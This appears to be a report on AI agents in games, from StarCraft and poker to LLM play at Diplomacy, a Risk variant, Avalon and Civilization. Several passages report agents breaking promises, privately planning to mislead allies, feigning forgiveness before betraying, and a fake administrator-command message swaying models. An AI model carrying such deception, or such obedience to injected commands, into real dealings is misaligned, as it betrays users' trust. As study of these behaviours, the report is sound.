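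DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that an early version won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It played one race on one map and could see all visible units without moving a camera. A prototype with a more human-like camera then lost to Komincz.

The final version of AlphaStar used a camera, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races. DeepMind entered it anonymously in online matches, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league. This was a strong result under fairer conditions, but the matches left two weaknesses largely untested. The publisher had changed the selection of maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the four that AlphaStar had already trained on. Opponents also didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they couldn't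 study it over many games as the Capture the Flag testers had. Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### The cost of specialist training

OpenAI's Greg Brockman estimated that people may need up to 20,000 hours to become professionally skilled at Dota, PCGamesInsider.biz reports. Using that as the length of a human career gives a rough comparison.

| System | Practice | Hours | Human careers |
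|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag agents | 450,000 five-minute games | 37,500 | about 2 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | up to 200 years | 1.75 million | about 90 |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 390 million | about 20,000 |

The people who played against the Capture the Flag agents in the tournament were not professionals. They had played similar games before, but had only two practice matches against simple bots. This context matters for the first row, where the agents look almost human. The AlphaStar row covers only the early version. To train the final version, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at a time for each agent over 44 days. If those matches ran at normal speed, each agent had about 1,900 years of practice.

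Nobody could gather this much experience outside a simulation. OpenAI's practice games ran at about half normal speed, so the system gained its experience by playing a huge number of them at once. The learning updates for OpenAI Five took 770 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to a machine performing a million billion operations a second for more than two years. These updates accounted for only about 30% of the cost of the training run.

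The method also used experience inefficiently. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent. The mice in the labyrinth, by contrast, learned their route from about ten rewards.

Berner and colleagues suggest that their approach could master any continuous contest between two teams with opposite interests, if computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulated copies of it. Even if they are right, few contests between companies or states have only two sides, and nobody has an accurate simulator of them.

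### What the agents learned about teamwork

In a group contest, members may leave the effort to their teammates. OpenAI's designers addressed this with a setting called "team spirit", which determined how much each hero learned from its own reward and how much from the team's. At 0, each hero learned only from its own reward, and at 1, all five shared rewards equally. A setting of 0 worked best at the very start of training, probably because a beginner can more easily connect its own actions with its own rewards. Intermediate values soon did better, and the designers eventually raised the setting to 1.

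By then, no hero could gain by letting the others do the work. The five copies also ran the same network and had almost the same information, so they had little reason to disagree. They could learn when to fight together and which hero should get the most resources, but not how to persuade a reluctant teammate or detect a disloyal one.

The Capture the Flag agents had separate networks and more varied partners. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate around. Later they mostly stopped and spent more time defending their base, which suggests they had learned to divide the work. One artificial neuron became active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, which shows that the network kept track of the teammate's situation.

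Both systems could play alongside people without having trained with them. In a survey, participants in the Capture the Flag tournament rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. OpenAI was surprised by how well its agents worked with people, because the agents had trained only with copies of themselves as teammates. The commentator Sheever, who played on a mixed team, said that a computer-controlled hero had sacrificed itself for her and that "he believed in me". OpenAI's article reports these impressions but gives no win rates for mixed teams. The agents may have been generous partners because their training rewarded them for treating every teammate as a copy of themselves, which would be dangerous with a teammate who had other goals.

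### Self-play since 2025

Researchers have since applied self-play to language models, mainly to improve their reasoning rather than their teamwork. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on two-player, zero-sum text games. Training against a fixed opponent failed, but models that played against themselves kept improving because their opponent improved with them.

SPIRAL also corrected for unequal roles in a game. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and the player who moves first wins 70% of the time. A win for the first player is then 0.3 better than expected, while a win for the second player is 0.7 better. Training on these differences avoids rewarding the model for having the easier role.

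Some of this work comes closer to group contests. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) cites earlier studies in which self-play improved agents' strategies in negotiation and in Werewolf, a party game where a hidden minority tries to deceive the rest. The paper itself aimed to make a model's reasoning sounder. A later paper in this area, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, appeared in September 2026.

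A general model could also take on a team game without years of specialist practice. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the world's best team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. Grok 5 would watch the screen through a camera, react no faster than a person, and learn by reading about the game and experimenting, according to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025). T1, the champions, accepted, but the two sides had not set a date by April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*.

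Such a match would test general ability much better than OpenAI Five's did, especially if the model had little practice and had to play with the full range of characters. Other possible routes include training one agent across many generated games and having AI coding agents write a program to play StarCraft. For now, specialist self-play has the clearest record against top human teams. It remains a good choice for a fixed game that takes little computing power to simulate, but not when the rules keep changing or a team gets only a few attempts, because most of its strength comes from practice that it would have no time to repeat.

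## How AI agents negotiate and form alliances

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar became strong at two-sided contests through self-play. When more than two sides compete, some can gain by helping each other, which they usually arrange by talking. One of the first AI successes against several strong human opponents at once came in a game where players cannot negotiate this way.

### Six players who cannot talk

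In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, each player holds two private cards and bets over four rounds as shared cards appear on the table. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained Pluribus entirely by self-play, without data from human games.

After each practice hand, the program calculated how much more or less it would have earned from each alternative to its decisions. It could do this because it had access to the strategy of every copy at the table. For each action, it kept a running total of these differences, called regret. If calling had a regret of 30, raising had a regret of 10 and folding was below zero, the program would, under the usual rule, call 75% of the time, raise 25% of the time and never fold. Eight days of this on a single server cost about $144 and produced a rough strategy for the whole game.

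During a match, Pluribus improved on the rough strategy by searching ahead. It assumed that each opponent might continue with the rough strategy or with one of three variants that folded, called or raised more often. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding before it acted on the real one. A player who bets only with the best cards reveals them by betting, so Pluribus had to bet with both strong and weak hands.

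Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against thirteen professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at the game. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet. That is a high rate against such players, but the standard error was 2.5, so the true margin could be much smaller. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and Pluribus won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

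Theory did not guarantee this result. In a two-player zero-sum game, this kind of training approaches an equilibrium strategy, which cannot lose on average if the rules favour neither side. With six players, the training may never reach an equilibrium. Even if it did, Pluribus could lose if its opponents followed a different equilibrium or worked together, as a player could in the three-person game of heads or tails.

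Pluribus may have won regardless because poker gives players few chances to cooperate, as *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, suggested three years later. The organisers also hid the professionals' identities from one another, which would have made a secret partnership difficult. Pluribus played a fixed strategy that never adapted to its opponents. It could play without deciding whom to trust, which a player in a game of alliances has to do every turn.

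### When a promise can be believed

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send and aren't binding. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cheap talk can change the outcome of a game even among perfectly rational players. Whether a listener should believe it depends on what the speaker would gain from being believed.

Suppose France and Germany must each send an army to either Belgium or Denmark. If both armies go to the same place, each country gains 3, and otherwise neither gains anything. France says it will go to Belgium. If Germany believes this and goes there, France does best by going there too. France would also have no reason to name Belgium if it were planning to go to Denmark, so Germany can believe the message.

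Now suppose the two countries share a border and each can keep the peace or attack. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma: each country gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. France promises peace. Germany learns nothing from the promise, because France would want Germany to believe it whether or not France meant to keep it. An attack works best on a neighbour who isn't expecting one.

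A shared future can make the same promise believable. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability γ, and that Germany will attack in every later round if France betrays it once. France compares

3 / (1 − γ) from keeping the peace, with 5 + γ / (1 − γ) from attacking now

Keeping the peace is at least as good as breaking it when γ is ½ or more, so France should keep its word as long as the game is at least as likely to continue as to end. The threat of retaliation weakens near the end of the game, and it cannot deter an attack that wins outright. Other players could also punish France, but only if they hear about the broken promise, and in many of these games the talks are private.

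### How Cicero matched its messages to its plans

Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, was the first program to reach human level at Diplomacy with negotiation in ordinary language. An earlier program by the same developers, trained through self-play, was superhuman in two-player versions of the game. It did poorly in games with several people, even without conversation, because it had learned conventions that its human allies didn't share. The developers therefore trained Cicero on 125,261 online games between people, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in all.

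Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, it predicted again what every player would do. It started from a model that imitated people, which estimated how likely a human player would be to make each move given the position and the conversation so far. It then adjusted these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player. In simplified form, the probability of a move *a* is proportional to

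τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability the imitation model assigns to move a, Q(a) is that move's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction stays to human habits.

Suppose England has promised to retreat, and people in this situation keep that promise 80% of the time. Attacking would be worth 1 more to England than retreating. With λ at 10, Cicero would estimate a 22% chance of an attack, barely above the human rate of 20%. The estimate rises to 40% with λ at 1, and to 93% with λ at 0.25. Cicero treated a promise as evidence of what a player would do, but gave it less weight when the player would gain by breaking it. It had no separate lie detector for use during play. In a real game the calculation takes many rounds, because the value of each player's move depends on what the others do.

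Cicero then chose its own best move against these predictions, with a much weaker pull towards human habits. It also picked a move for the other player, the one best for Cicero among those the player might plausibly accept. These two moves formed the "intent" of the next message. A fairly small language model (2.7 billion parameters) wrote messages to fit the intent. If the intent was for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the model might write a message asking Italy for that support.

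To teach the language model this link, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they implied. The moves players later made were unreliable labels because some players had lied or changed their minds, so the researchers trained a labelling model only on exchanges that appeared truthful. Diplomacy experts judged 93% of the resulting language model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model saw the board but not the intent.

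Finally, Cicero filtered its messages. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the plan, but missed about a third of them. A further check estimated how the other players would respond and blocked messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable, such as one that warned a neighbour of an attack.

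Bakhtin and colleagues show how these parts worked together in three versions of a position where Cicero, playing France, had offered to end a fight with England. In the first, England agreed, so Cicero expected England to withdraw and pulled back its own fleet. In the second, England replied that it couldn't trust France, so Cicero expected an attack. It used its fleet to attack Edinburgh and left its armies on the coast to defend. In the third, England agreed on condition that France also move two armies away from the coast. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept armies on the coast, since moving them would have left it too exposed.

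### Cicero's results and the dispute over them

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among the seven players in a game would give each about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

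The league's five-minute negotiation periods probably helped Cicero. It sometimes contradicted itself, but people in a hurry make similar mistakes, so its errors stood out less. Longer negotiations would give opponents more time to notice these errors and to make detailed plans that Cicero would have to follow.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and other researchers later disputed this, arguing that Cicero had broken promises and deceived its allies. Cicero's design helps explain the disagreement, because it could make Cicero an unreliable ally even if it never told a direct lie. Cicero normally described the move it was planning, so most of its messages could be sincere when it sent them. But it made a new plan after every message and played the latest one, and it did not have to tell an ally that the plan had changed.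 The filter that blocked harmful messages also let it stay silent about an attack.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributed Cicero's success mainly to superior strategy rather than communication. This fits with Cicero's developers' acknowledgement that the program evaluated its messages only in terms of moves on the current turn. It didn't model how messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so it could arrange a joint attack but couldn't deliberately build trust for later turns.

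AI agents have since improved at the tactical side of Diplomacy without negotiating. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general language model to the version of the game in which players cannot talk. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, or around 10⁴⁸ combinations. DipLLM chooses one unit's order at a time, based on its earlier choices, so it faces only about 26 options at each step. It beat Cicero after training on an estimated 1.5% as much data.

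### General-purpose models at the Diplomacy table

Language models can now play full Diplomacy without special training, if a harness describes the board to them well enough. Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lists each unit's legal moves, the nearest enemies and the nearest cities worth capturing. It also keeps a private diary for each player and a record of which powers that player regards as friends or enemies. A model small enough to run on a home computer could finish a game this way.

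To compare models, the researchers had each one play France 20 times against six copies of the same small model. A player earned points for surviving, for the supply centres it held at the end and for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the lowest of the twelve published scores was 29.4. With so few games, the top scores were too close to tell which model was best. No people took part, so the ranking doesn't show whether any of these models had reached Cicero's level.

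The wording of the prompt strongly affected how the models played. They tended to leave their units where they were, which wastes turns. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, one small model, Mistral-Small, cut its share of stationary orders from 59% to 24%. Another won nine games out of ten, up from three. Some apparently poor strategy in language models may therefore be excessive caution that a few sentences in the prompt can remove.

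Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each, and found that the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, but broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit. The researchers interpret this as strategic, because the models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. But support orders are hard to write correctly, and these models often got them wrong, so some of the apparent betrayals may have been failed attempts to help. These would harm an ally just as much, but involve no deceit.

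Negotiation may also restrain a strong player. When the researchers removed it, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 had held back from taking its neighbours' territory because it was on good terms with them. With 20 games per condition, this is weak evidence, but it fits a real problem in alliances, because a player who wants to win must eventually overtake its allies.

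In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of messages to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies persuaded more of them than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message disguised as an administrator's command was about as successful as the best of these and shifted relations more than twice as much. Human diplomats don't have this weakness, but an AI negotiator that treats a rival's message as an instruction could lose an alliance or a war because of one message.

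### People and models in the same contest

*Cooperate to Compete* offers a more direct comparison with people. It is a simplified version of the board game Risk in which four players fight over 12 territories. Ten territories form four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two are chokepoints between them. Each player has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs of regions, so any two players want either the same land or entirely different land, and neither knows which at the start.

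Players see only the territories they own or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but the rules don't enforce deals. The player can also place two support troops, which it can't use for itself, on opponents' territory. Two players with different objectives can therefore strengthen each other without giving up troops they could have used themselves, but each gift also helps a rival who may win first.

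The researchers recruited 40 students and faculty from their own university, who played 82 games, each with one person and three AI opponents. They then had AI agents play from the same 82 starting positions. The agents came from a pool of six models, ranging from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to much weaker ones. People won 41.5% of their games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, and the mixed pool averaged 22.0%, compared with an even share of 25%.

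The difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance, and 82 games are too few to rule out a gap of ten points either way. Both figures also come mainly from games against the mixed pool, so they don't measure who would win a series of direct matches. Most participants were probably new to the game, since the researchers invented the rules and each person played only one to six times. Experienced players or professional negotiators might do considerably better. The experiment does establish that a leading model from early 2026 could match educated beginners at a game of shifting alliances without special training.

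People and models got similar results in different ways. Models reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations. People did so less often, though the paper gives inconsistent figures, with 73.5% in its introduction and results table and 83.5% in one passage. People accepted a first offer in 56% of deals, compared with 68% for the mixed pool and 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The clearest difference was in how much support players promised and how much they were promised in return. People promised an average of 0.06 acts of support per deal and obtained promises of 0.35. Gemini 3.1 Pro promised 0.52, almost twice the 0.27 it obtained. O'Neill and colleagues note that companies train these models to be helpful assistants, which can conflict with playing to win. Gemini still won about as often as people did, so it must have made up for this imbalance elsewhere, perhaps in its choice of attacks.

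People kept 65% of their agreements, compared with 70% for the mixed pool of AI agents and 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People were significantly less reliable only in comparison with Gemini, although the paper's summary applies this finding to AI agents in general. The gap between people and the pool could easily be chance. Gemini was also more deceptive than the pool, with private notes that showed an intention to mislead in 31% of negotiations, compared with 20%. An agent can keep every agreement and still deceive its partner, for example by hiding that both of them need the same region.

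In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid its conflicting objective from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive, accepted Blue's support for several more turns, and won by attacking Blue on turn 17. The researchers hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, although the instructions called the negotiation tool "collude".

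The researchers then changed the rules or instructions for one agent at a time, over 162 starting positions.

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Ask for more support | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that couldn't negotiate won little more than half as often as before. Its three rivals could still make deals with one another, so the drop measures how much an agent loses by being left out rather than how much negotiation benefits all the players. Keeping to one partner also seemed to hurt, but that result was not statistically significant.

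Adding no more than three sentences to the prompt produced each of the three gains at the bottom of the table. The agent told to deceive when necessary did so in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, yet it still kept 62% of its agreements. The gains may not carry over to games against people, because the opponents were models that accept most offers. Each game also has at most one winner, so if all four agents bargained harder or lied more, their average chance of winning could not rise above 25%.

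### Bluffing, bargaining and hidden roles

Other games isolate some of the skills that Diplomacy combines. In February 2026, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues) tested ten leading models at two-player poker over 900,000 hands. The models played every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to limit the effect of luck. They could see the previous hands in each block of 100, including their opponent's cards, which gave them a chance to learn the opponent's habits.

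GPT-5.2 beat every opponent and won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. This is almost ten times Pluribus's margin over the professionals, mostly because the other models played so badly. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, while a player who folded every hand would have lost only 75, given blinds of 1 and 2 and alternating positions. The results rank the models against one another but don't show that any of them could beat a professional.

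The ranking changed completely in Werewolf, a game that depends on talk. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who remove a villager each night. By day, everyone debates and votes to eliminate a suspect. One villager, the Seer, can learn other players' roles but has to persuade the rest to believe it. A werewolf can make the same claim, so the claim alone gives the others very little reason to believe it. Over 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest both as werewolves and as villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did noticeably worse as the Seer.

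Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strategic ability has several separate parts and that a model's rank in one game poorly predicts its rank in another. They didn't include human players in either game, and AI laboratories have since released stronger models.

Models also have trouble negotiating when they don't need to trust each other. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts a trading game in which every trade is binding. Players exchange resources, turn them into more valuable ones, and make sealed bids for long-term assets. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did well compared with smaller models, but agents generally bargained passively and sometimes misjudged what goods were worth. For example, they overpaid for ships, which serve as the currency for bids, possibly because ships sounded more important than they were under the rules.

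Bluffing was harder still for cheaper models. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested them on a card game in which a player can make a face-down offer for an opponent's cards and may fill it with worthless money. The opponent either accepts without looking or makes a counteroffer, and any counteroffer worth more than zero defeats a pure bluff. Two simple programs with fixed rules ranked above most of the seven language models. One mainly kept track of the cards and money that everyone had seen. The models had the same information but used it less well, and some bid against themselves or started trades when they had no money. The study tested only low-cost models set to reason briefly, so the best models would probably do better.

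### Reputation across repeated games

In all these experiments, an agent could betray its partners in one game and start the next with a clean record. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, let agents remember earlier games of Avalon, another game of hidden roles. Three of the five players are good and two are secretly evil. Leaders propose teams for missions, everyone votes, and an evil player on an approved team can make the mission fail. Five copies of GPT-5.1 with names such as Alice and Bob played 50 games in a row. After each game, the roles became public and every agent wrote notes about the others to use in the next game.

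The agents soon cited past games in their arguments. After 20 games, Ellawela counted how often the notes described each player in favourable terms such as "trustworthy" or "reliable". In the remaining games, the two players with the best reputations joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the worst. The difference was still 38% after excluding teams that players had chosen for themselves.

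However, these reputations had little to do with who deserved trust. All five agents ran the same model, and the game assigned new roles at random each time, so the others couldn't tell from Alice's record of loyalty which side she was on now. She may have earned her reputation by drawing good roles early on. Some agents noticed the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had turned evil. Past behaviour is more informative in a lasting alliance between companies or states, because the partners' interests don't change at random between deals.

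Memory also lets a player build trust in order to betray it later. In Avalon, an evil player can let early missions succeed, gain the others' confidence and sabotage a later one. This happened in 36% of 76 games where the agents reasoned only briefly, and in 75% of 12 games where they had more time to think. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the calculation for France and Germany. Keeping a promise benefits a player while much of the game remains, and an agent that looks further ahead can also see when that benefit will end.

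## How AI agents manage long strategy games

A broken promise in Diplomacy usually comes to light within a turn or two, but in Civilization, where each player builds an empire over hundreds of turns, the full harm of a poor decision on turn 30 may not show until turn 300. Some AI agents play every turn of such a game themselves, and the ones tested in early 2026 usually lost to the game's built-in opponents. Others write a program that then plays without them, and the best of these programs beat even opponents that cheat.

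### Why length makes a game harder

Suppose two players each earn 10 points a turn. The first keeps every point, while the second spends its first ten turns' income on granaries and markets, which raise its income to 15 points a turn from then on. After 20 turns the first player leads by 200 to 150. They draw level on turn 30, and by turn 60 the second player leads by 750 to 600, so judging the players by their scores on turn 20 would have favored the wrong one.

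In a 60-turn game, a player who starts the same investment halfway through only just recovers what they put in. A player who discovers the investment's value later than that can't use the discovery until the next game.

Real strategy games involve many such choices at once. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. It describes six areas, including technology, expansion and the army, that compete for what the cities produce. Language models tended to put too much production into the army when a threat appeared and to neglect buildings whose benefits come slowly. Some decisions, such as where to found a city, are also hard to reverse.

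A full game of Civilization takes thousands of actions and ends in a single result, so an agent learns very little from that result about which of its actions mattered. A single reward at the end of each game was too little for the Capture the Flag agents to learn from.

### A higher score can mean a worse position

Freeciv does show each player a running score, based on things like population, technologies and wonders. In October 2026, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured how often that score misleads. They compared pairs of positions, A and B. If S is the score now and Y the score at the end of the game, a pair is a "scoreboard trap" when

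S(A) > S(B) but Y(A) < Y(B)

To estimate Y, the researchers saved a game, had Freeciv's built-in players finish it eight times and averaged the final scores. They left out pairs whose averages were too close to rank reliably.

In Freeciv, 26% of the pairs were traps. The rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last, presumably because late investments have little time to produce returns. Across eight games, the rate ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello, where the visible score is the lead in discs. The two positions in each pair came from different games, so luck with the map could explain some of the traps. But when Liu and colleagues compared runs from the same start at the same turn, about a fifth of the pairs were still traps until turn 69.

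Leading language models were bad at spotting traps, which are pairs of positions where the one with the higher visible score ends up worse. When asked which position would end better, five models were right about only 26% to 34% of the traps, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-6 Astra did best. The models were right about roughly 80% of the other pairs, so they seem mostly to have followed the visible score. Warning them that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on traps to 38% at most. If 26% of pairs are traps, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 69% of the time overall, compared with 74% for always picking the higher score.

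A much smaller model reached 78% on traps after training on 10,800 pairs with known outcomes, but only 59% under a different set of Freeciv rules that it hadn't seen. The built-in players finished the games, so "better" here means better when those players take over. A stronger player might make good use of a position that they would waste.

Liu and colleagues then used this trained judge to reward another small model for improving its position during play. In training on games with 80 turns left, the model gained 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 when the only reward came at the end and 0.8 when the reward was the visible score. Over full games of 120 turns, the advantage almost disappeared. The best agent trained with the judge finished on 23.4 points, compared with 23.2 for agents trained on the final result and 23.3 for those trained on the visible score. The judge's ratings hardly distinguished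 between positions in the first 30 turns, when much of the game's direction is set.

### Goals with deadlines

Jin and colleagues built SAGA to improve long-term play without any training. It uses one language model in several roles. A central planner reads a short summary of the game and looks up details when it needs them. It sends separate instructions for the cities, the army and so on, so an attack can change the military plan without stopping work on a granary. Every six turns, the system checks its progress and sets new goals with deadlines, such as researching the alphabet within seven turns.

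Over ten games of 150 turns, SAGA averaged 60.7 points, while the best of five rival designs averaged 47.8. That lead could be due to chance. The difference in buildings was clearer, with SAGA averaging 16.3 and the other designs at most 7.5.

Removing the agent's short-term goals cut the number of technologies from 13.4 to 5.9 and the number of buildings from 16.3 to 5.9, but did not weaken its army. The agent still reacted to threats, but it dropped research partway through and switched production before buildings were complete.

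SAGA's good organisation didn't make up for a weak model when Liu and colleagues ran it with the same small model they had used for their trained agents. It scored 13.2 points, more than the other untrained designs but far below the trained agents' 23, and the game rejected 42% of its decisions as invalid.

### CivBench: one agent running an empire

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, tested whether larger models could run an empire in Civilization VI from start to finish. Their results appeared in September 2026. One agent plays against the game's built-in opponents for up to 330 turns. There are six ways to win, including conquest, scientific progress and spreading a culture or religion, so an agent has to watch for rivals who are winning in a different way from its own. (Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, use the same name for a separate test in Civilization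 V, which tracks an agent's progress during the game because wins and losses alone give too little information.)

The agent plays through 76 tools, each of which reports part of the game as text or carries out an action. A human player sees a map, moving units and warning banners all at once, but the agent sees almost nothing until it calls a tool. For example, an enemy soldier two tiles from one of its cities appears only when the agent requests a list of its units. All the agents received a guide that explained this and recommended checking every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns.

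The agents won three of 23 games. All three were science victories on the easier of two maps, at the fourth of the game's eight difficulty levels.

| Model | Games | Wins | Follow-through score | Defeats without a late check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 48.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 65.8% | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 63.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | not scored | 0 of 1 |

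The table covers too few games to show which model plays best. Andrews and colleagues focused instead on two measures of how the agents played.

One measure is the share of an agent's tool calls that it uses to monitor the wider game, excluding housekeeping such as ending a turn. An agent that made 2,000 calls and used 30 of them to ask about diplomacy or rivals' progress would score 1.5%. Actual scores ranged from about 1% to 2%. Agents checked progress towards victory only once every 30 to 75 turns, though they were advised to check every 20.

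In all 20 defeats, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed a rival close to winning. In eight of them, the agent didn't check at all during the last 20 turns.

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), an account by one of CivBench's developers, describes one such failure. Halfway through the game, the agent had the best trade network on the map and alliances on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns, it overlooked French culture spreading through every city. By the time it noticed, no peaceful countermeasure worked. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won.

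The other measure is how often an agent does what it says it will do. The agents kept a diary in which they wrote plans for the next five to ten turns. If N is the number of plans, Y the number carried out within ten turns and P the number partly carried out, the follow-through score is

(Y + 0.5P) / N

Suppose an agent plans to build a library, found a second city and check its rivals' progress. Ten turns later, it has built the library and done part of the work towards the city, but has not checked its rivals' progress. With half credit for the city, it scores 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. The models scored between 48% and 66%. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%, so most of the missing actions weren't simply late.

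A low score doesn't always mean bad play. An agent that cancels a new city because an army is approaching loses marks for a sensible decision. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score and the most wins, but it won only twice, which is weak evidence. The scores also come from only 142 plans, and there are no results for people or simple programs playing through the same tools, so it is hard to say how poor the scores are.

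Better monitoring might not have prevented these defeats. In 12 of the 20, the agents checked during the last 20 turns and still lost. Some threats may need a response much earlier, as the French one did. It would be easy to make the harness run the checks automatically, but Andrews and colleagues haven't tested whether this would win more games.

The models that Andrews and colleagues ran in April 2026 are also no longer the latest. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra its flagship in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Results from other games suggest rapid progress since April. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely beat this strategy card game a few months earlier but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

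In October 2026, four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in about 27 hours (Engadget, *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*). They divided up the work, shared what they learned and kept to a plan through 605 deaths. Newer models can evidently pursue a goal for much longer than CivBench's results might suggest. But Minecraft has no rival empire that can win while the agent is attending to something else.

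### Programs that play alone

In *Compiled Agency*, also published in September, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked a coding agent (a language model that can write and run software) to write a program that could play a game without using the model. They gave the agent a description of the game, a way to connect to it and an empty file for the program. The agent received no example code, time limit or budget, and could run as many practice games as it liked. When it decided to stop, the program in the file was its final answer.

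The final test used held-out cases, which the agent couldn't have seen during development. For StarCraft II and Freeciv, it consisted of 16 games. The researchers also saved a copy of each earlier version of the program and later ran many of these copies through the same test, which showed when the program improved and whether the agent had discarded a better version. About 12 minutes into one session, GPT-6 Astra had a program that won all 16 games, but the one it submitted won only 12. Luck may account for part of that difference.

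Three GPT-6 Astra sessions worked on each of the tasks below. The table compares their average success with that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

| Opponent | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, strongest fair level | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating level | 0% | 69% |
| Freeciv, one opponent, normal level | 4.7% | 100% |

The cheating opponent in StarCraft II can see the whole map and gathers resources faster than the rules normally allow. GPT-6 Astra's three programs each played 16 games against it and won 16, 5 and 12, so one session could produce a much better StarCraft program than another, even with the same model and task. In Freeciv, its three programs conquered their opponent in all 48 games.

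The agents achieved this partly by running experiments. In one StarCraft II session, the agent's program won a practice game but took almost all the allowed time. The agent added code to record what was happening and found that the program kept no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so its army wandered instead of attacking them. The agent then wrote a systematic search, and the program won the same scenario in 67% less time. The finished program won 14 of its 16 exam games.

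Agents that diagnosed a problem correctly didn't always write a good program. In a Freeciv session, five new groups of settlers disappeared, and the agent twice added escorts because it assumed that enemies had killed them. It then found in the game's log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. The agent fixed the problem and confirmed that the next group survived, but its program still won only two of 16 games. Another session ran for about 190 hours and produced a program that won none.

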